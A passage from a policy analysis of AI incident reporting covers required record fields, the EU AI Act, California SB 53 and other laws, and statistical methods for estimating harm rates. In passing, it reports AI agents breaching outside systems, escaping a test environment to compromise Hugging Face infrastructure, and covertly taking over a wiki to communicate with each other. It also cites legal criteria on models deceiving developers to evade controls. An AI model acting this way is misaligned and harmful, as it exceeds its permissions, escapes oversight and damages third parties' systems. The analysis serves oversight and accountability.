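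A record also needs a written rule for linking the system to the harm. Counting every crash that involves an automated car and classifying the crashes afterwards works well, but the same approach wouldn't work for a popular chatbot. If a chatbot has 100 million weekly users and 0.5 percent of them die each year from any cause, about 9,600 will die in an average week, nearly all for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. NHTSA can use a 30-second window because a car's software affects a crash almost immediately, but a conversation may influence someone weeks later.

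A better rule for chatbots would count an event only if something the system wrote or did relates to the harm, such as a conversation about suicide before a suicide. It would miss subtle influences. Companies would record contribution and fault in separate fields, where they could enter "not yet known" and update them later.

Two more fields should be compulsory: the model version and the degree of autonomy. Without the version, nobody can tell whether an update fixed a problem or caused it. For autonomy, four levels might be enough:

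1. The system gave information.
2. It made a recommendation that a person accepted.
3. It acted after a person approved the action.
4. It acted without approval.

These fields are hard to fill in. A hospital that buys an AI product may not know which model runs inside it, and one product may send different requests to different models. The developer would have to attach an identifier to each output, and the hospital would have to store it. Companies may also regard version details as trade secrets, as some carmakers do.

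### Keeping the counts comparable

A reporting rule written in 2026 will need changes, because AI products change quickly. When NHTSA changed its vehicle order in June 2025, it switched to the new rules on a single day, which left a break in the series of counts. A regulator can avoid this by having companies report under both the old and new rules for a year.

Suppose 200 events in the overlap year meet the old rule and 150 meet the new one. Analysts can multiply the older counts by 0.75 to make them roughly comparable with the new ones. The overlap would give companies extra work for a year and keep a badly written rule in force longer. The ratio could also become outdated. If the new rule excludes minor events and these later become more common, 0.75 will be too high. Keeping the definitions of a few serious outcomes, such as deaths and hospital admissions, the same in every version helps.

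### Public narratives and a second source

Outsiders need a public account of each event to classify it themselves. But a chatbot transcript can contain the most private details of someone's life, and a full description of a cyberattack might help the next attacker. A frank account can also help someone sue the company that reports the event. One compromise is to publish what happened, remove personal details, delay technical details that attackers could use, and keep the company's analysis of its own mistakes confidential. Readers would learn less about causes, but companies would have less reason to write vague reports.

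The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers that redact their published safety frameworks to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and to keep the full text for five years. The same rule would work well for incident narratives.

Companies shouldn't be the only source of incident reports. In September 2026, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw, but OpenAI said it couldn't confirm this. The company hadn't filed an official incident report with the European Union, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. A regulator that relied only on company reports would have had no record of the event.

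A second list also lets analysts estimate how many cases both lists missed, but only if the lists are reasonably independent. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI makes independence harder to achieve. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) explains that developers who sign the code must look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases. This helps them find problems, but if a company finds a case in the AI Incident Database and reports it, the overlap between the two lists grows and the usual formula will underestimate the total. Recording how the company first learned of each case would let analysts remove those matches.

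### Filing usage data

Companies should also report how much people use their systems, broken down by model version, country and type of use. Monthly totals would be enough, but companies should file them even in months without incidents.

Usage figures are commercially sensitive, and a company could inflate them by counting automated activity that nobody sees. Reporting usage in broad bands, such as "1 to 2 billion conversations", would protect most secrets. A band that wide adds at most a twofold uncertainty to a harm rate, which is small compared with the uncertainty about missed cases.

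### What the laws ask for

Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI agents have broken into someone else's computers. When OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached an Australian government portal for health statistics, it waited a month before emailing the government at a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

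Some states and the EU have their own rules. The table compares them with the OECD's common reporting framework, a voluntary template for describing AI incidents.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Public access | Usage data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest cases | No public register | Not required |
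| EU AI Act, Article 55 (most powerful general-purpose models) | The same definition of a serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | No public register | Not in the Code's list of contents |
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" involving the largest models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Closed to records requests; anonymized yearly summary from 2027 | Not required |
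| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Nearly the same as California's | 72 hours | Probably as limited as in California | Probably not required |
| OECD common reporting framework | Actual harm (an incident) or plausible future harm (a hazard) | None | Depends on who uses it | No agreed measure |

The New York entries marked "probably" are inferences from the act's similarity to California's SB 53. According to the Mountain View Voice, New York's governor credited SB 53 as the basis for the act. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also has a 72-hour deadline and takes effect at the start of 2027.

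H.R. 9333, a federal bill introduced in June 2026, would define terms such as "failure", "hazard" and "safety incident" and start with voluntary reporting. McGregor expects a difficult political fight over its terms and thresholds.

### Whether the European duty began in August 2026

The EU's incident reporting rules probably have no practical effect yet for most of the systems they were meant to cover. Santoro wrote in April 2026 that the rules would take effect that August. The AI Act became generally applicable on August 2, but the EU had just postponed some of its main provisions. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives December 2, 2027, as the new date for the rules on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing. The date is August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The National Law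 Review lists medical devices, machinery and toys as examples.

Article 73 of the act, which contains the reporting duty for high-risk systems, has little to apply to until December 2027. The article itself wasn't postponed, but the rules for deciding which systems count as high-risk were. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published draft guidance on the article in September 2025 but hadn't published the final version by the time of the postponement.

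When the duty does apply, the company will first have to judge its own system's role in the incident. The guide *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting* says that a provider must report once it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. NHTSA avoided this problem by requiring companies to report crashes whether or not they think their software contributed. Several other terms in the definition are vague, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes broad criticism from industry.

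Most reports will go to an authority in the country where the incident happened, and by mid-2026 only a few countries had told the European Commission whom to contact. Developers that build a system on their own general-purpose model will report some incidents to the EU's central AI Office instead, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A central office should make it easier to recognize when reports from several countries describe the same failure.

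### The first reports about general-purpose models

Article 55 imposes a separate European duty on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. It has applied since August 2025, and the EU didn't postpone it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office.

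It isn't clear that OpenAI had to report the incident. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure stopped working, and the damage to property may not have been serious enough. Fischer and Presta consider the question open. Herbosch and Bastians argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but they aren't binding.

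Sources disagree on how many reports OpenAI filed. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) says the company also filed one about a dormant German-language wiki that its agents had taken over and used to talk to each other. Ten days later, Euractiv, which had spoken to the Commission, reported that OpenAI had not filed a report about the wiki. Euractiv is probably right, but outsiders can't check because there is no public register. By Euractiv's account, one of the three OpenAI incidents led to a formal report. A count based on these reports would depend heavily on how each company interprets "serious".

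The AI Office found the disclosure in the Hugging Face report insufficient and opened an investigation into OpenAI. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the investigation as the first enforcement test of the rules. Under the Code of Practice, reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but the AI Office can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. If regulators investigate reported incidents more thoroughly than unreported ones, some companies will report less.

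The Code also mentions near misses, which the act doesn't. Hennis explains that developers must consider near misses when they reassess risks but don't have to report them. Companies may therefore be building up internal records of less serious events, and an auditor could learn a lot from a random sample of those records.

### A very high threshold in California

SB 53 covers only foundation models, large general-purpose models, trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. An incident qualifies if it meets one of four conditions:

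1. Someone gains unauthorized access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of the model, and someone dies or gets hurt.
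4. The model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A chatbot that encouraged one person's suicide probably wouldn't meet the definition, because nobody had lost control of it. A robotaxi that killed a pedestrian probably wouldn't either, because the law is about general-purpose models. According to Fischer and Presta, none of the recent cases of AI agents breaking out of test environments has clearly met it.

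The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives the reports through an online portal. Members of the public can use it too, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Their reports could provide a second source, but the office doesn't have to review them, as it does developers' reports. The law requires the form to ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The law doesn't require the form to ask for the model's version or how much the model is used.

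Few people will be able to read the reports. The public can't obtain them through records requests, and even the versions sent to legislators may leave out whatever companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). The first yearly summary is due on January 1, 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). If it contains few incidents or none, that will mainly reflect the high threshold and won't be good evidence that AI rarely harms anyone.

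### Learning or measurement

People disagree about whether incident reports should be used for measurement at all. One view is that they exist to help engineers learn from failures. McGregor started the AI Incident Database with aviation in mind. Aviation investigators study each accident in detail, and the whole industry can read their findings. McGregor argues that this kind of learning depends on a "blameless safety culture", in which people report failures because they trust that the purpose is to prevent the next one.

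A database meant for learning from incidents doesn't need representative cases, and a near miss may be as useful as an injury. It can also favor unusual new cases over repeat reports of familiar ones, although that makes it worse for counting. On this view, people who want a rate should use surveys, audits or random samples of system logs, where they know the odds of selecting each case.

Measuring harms could also discourage companies from reporting them. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* cites the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that people who know how they are assessed start to optimize the measure instead of its underlying goal. If a regulator ranked AI companies by reported harms, the easiest way for a company to improve its rank would be to report fewer. Voluntary reporting is already limited. The Mountain View Voice cites a study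 in which only three of 13 AI companies regularly reported incidents.

Santoro disagrees, arguing that people will use counts to make policy whether or not anyone designed them for that, so publishing them without a denominator can mislead. For example, Stanford's AI Index shows the AI Incident Database's yearly totals beside charts of investment and performance. Insurers also need rates, because an insurer that can't estimate how often a product causes harm has to guess at a price or refuse cover. Santoro reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their exposure to AI-related claims. Santoro wants hospitals in particular to move from showing that they followed a procedure to showing how often patients come to harm.

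McGregor combines the learning view with claims about measurement. In the same post, McGregor calls the AI Incident Database "the world's standard measure of AI harms" and tells company lawyers that incident reporting is the best way to measure whether their products are becoming safer. That would be true only if a company found nearly all of its incidents, or at least a constant share of them, and knew how much people used the product.

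The EU's rules are closer to the learning view, with some accountability added. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* lists the purposes in the draft guidance as early warning, accountability, timely correction and public trust, which don't include measuring a harm rate.

The best solution is probably to run two systems that use the same definitions. Companies would report incidents so that others can learn from them, and an independent body would estimate harm rates from a random sample. Because both systems would define harm the same way, the sample would also show what share of harms the incident reports include. Companies would find it harder to manipulate a rate if they couldn't choose the sample. The main drawback is that someone outside the company would need access to its logs.

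### Sorting harms by how far they have spread

The AI Incident Database is working on a compromise with the research group MIT FutureTech and the nonprofit Arcadia Impact. The project, which Santoro advises, uses estimates of harm and deployment to sort types of AI harm into phases: rare occurrence, rapid expansion, and an endemic phase in which the harm is widespread and persistent. The team doesn't seem to have published any results yet.

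Classifying harms by phase would help policymakers even if the numbers were rough. A rare harm calls for close investigation of each case, a rapidly expanding one may need an urgent restriction, and an endemic one needs routine monitoring and help for victims.

A phase may also be easier to estimate than a rate, because it depends partly on growth. Suppose voice-cloning scams rise from 100 to 800 a year and a database records 5 percent of them throughout. Its count rises from 5 to 40, which is far too low in both years but still gives the correct eightfold increase.

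But the count would also rise from 5 to 40 if there were 100 scams in both years and the recorded share rose from 5 to 40 percent. A harm that is still spreading may appear to level off if journalists lose interest in it.

Deployment data would help explain real growth in incidents. If scams and the use of voice-cloning tools both grew eightfold, the number of scams per use would be unchanged, and limiting access might be the best response. If scams grew eightfold while use only doubled, scams per use would have quadrupled, and investigators would need to find out what had changed.

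### Estimating a harm rate

A rough estimate shows how much each kind of uncertainty matters. Suppose a chatbot has 2 billion conversations in a year, and investigators confirm 30 cases in which it contributed to a serious injury. They think their records include 5 to 50 percent of such cases.

The recorded rate is 30 / 2 billion, or 15 per billion conversations. To allow for missed cases, divide by the share recorded:

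harm rate = confirmed harms / (share recorded × conversations)

If the records include half of all harms, the true number is about 60 and the rate is 30 per billion. If they include 5 percent, the true number is about 600 and the rate is 300 per billion. Chance adds more uncertainty. The exact Poisson interval for a count of 30 is 20.2 to 42.8, and applying the same formula to those limits gives the last two columns.

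| Share recorded | Estimated harms | Rate per billion | Low, with chance | High, with chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 20 | 43 |
| 5% | 600 | 300 | 202 | 428 |

The rate could therefore be between about 20 and 430 per billion. The investigators chose the limits of 5 and 50 percent by judgment, so this range isn't a 95 percent confidence interval. A company that advertised the recorded rate of 15 per billion would understate the harm even on the most favorable assumption.

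The highest rate in the range is about 21 times the lowest. Chance accounts for a factor of about two, and uncertainty about the undercount for a factor of ten. More data of the same kind would therefore help little. With 300 confirmed harms in 20 billion conversations, the range would be 27 to 336 per billion, more than a twelvefold difference. Learning that the records include between 20 and 40 percent of harms would help much more. The original 30 cases would then give a range of 25 to 107 per billion, about a fourfold difference.

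### What a random sample of logs would add

These harms are too rare to measure the undercount by reading a simple random sample of conversations. Even at a rate of 430 per billion, a sample of 1 million conversations would contain 0.43 harms on average, and about two-thirds of such samples would contain none. By the rule of three, finding none would show only that the rate was below 3,000 per billion, which the investigators already knew.

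Having software pick out suspicious conversations first is more efficient. Suppose it flags 200,000 of the 2 billion. Reviewers read a random 10,000 of those and confirm 20 harms. They have read one flagged conversation in 20, so the flagged group should contain about 400 harms.

The software will also miss some harms. To estimate how many, the investigators can run it on the 30 cases they already know about. If it flags 24 of them, or 80 percent, the total is about 400 / 0.8, or 500 harms. That is 250 per billion conversations, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 160 to 400 that accounts for chance variation in both steps. The highest rate in this range is about 2.5 times the lowest, down from 21 times. The investigators also learn that their records include only about 6 percent of harms.

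The estimate assumes that the software detects unknown harms as easily as known ones, which is similar to the independence assumption in capture-recapture. It may not, because the known cases are probably more blatant. If the software caught only 40 percent of all harms, the rate would be 500 per billion, above the original range. Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations wouldn't settle this, because even if 1 million of them contained no harms, the rest could still contain up to 6,000. A second screening method that looks for different signs would be a better check.

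A chat log shows what the system wrote but often not what the person did next. Reviewers may find a dangerous answer about medication but be unable to tell whether anyone followed it. They could ask users for permission to contact them later, but the people who agree may differ from those who don't, and someone who died can't reply. A sample of logs is therefore better for measuring dangerous answers than injuries. Measuring dangerous answers is still useful because a company can act on them before anyone gets hurt.

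The main drawback is the loss of privacy, because reviewers would read conversations that users thought were private, and companies would have to keep logs that they might otherwise delete. Removing names and having reviewers work on secure computers would reduce the risk but not eliminate it. Reviewers also need clear instructions and a second opinion on difficult cases, since the two MIT reviewers often disagreed about severity.

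### Harms without a case to count

All these methods assume that harm comes in separate events, as when a robot crushes a worker or a car hits a pedestrian, but many AI harms don't happen that way. The OECD's terms cover seven types of harm, which Globaia lists as physical, environmental, economic, reputational, psychological, harm to the public interest, and violations of human rights. Only some of these usually have a victim, a date and a place to record.

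Sometimes the victims don't know that anything happened. Suppose hiring software screens 50,000 qualified applicants over the age of 50 and gives 8 percent of them an interview, compared with 10 percent of equally qualified younger applicants. The older applicants lose 1,000 interviews, but nobody can say which 1,000 people would have had one. An incident database therefore has no individual cases to collect, however good its reporting rules are. An auditor could still measure the harm by comparing the groups, or by submitting pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in age.

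Other harms are spread so thinly that no single person suffers much. A stream of fake videos might make millions of people slightly less willing to believe real news. Counting the videos or their viewers measures exposure, but estimating the effect would require an experiment or a comparison of similar groups who saw different numbers of the videos.

Delayed harms are hard to count, even in long-established systems. The census of deaths at work leaves out most illnesses, partly because a disease can appear decades after the exposure that caused it, when the worker has changed jobs several times. AI could cause a similarly delayed harm if doctors who rely on it for years gradually lose the ability to spot its mistakes. No single missed diagnosis would prove this, so researchers would need to follow doctors with different levels of AI use over a long period and test their skills repeatedly.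 They would also need records of which systems each doctor used and how often, which hospitals would have to start keeping long before anyone knew which harm to look for.
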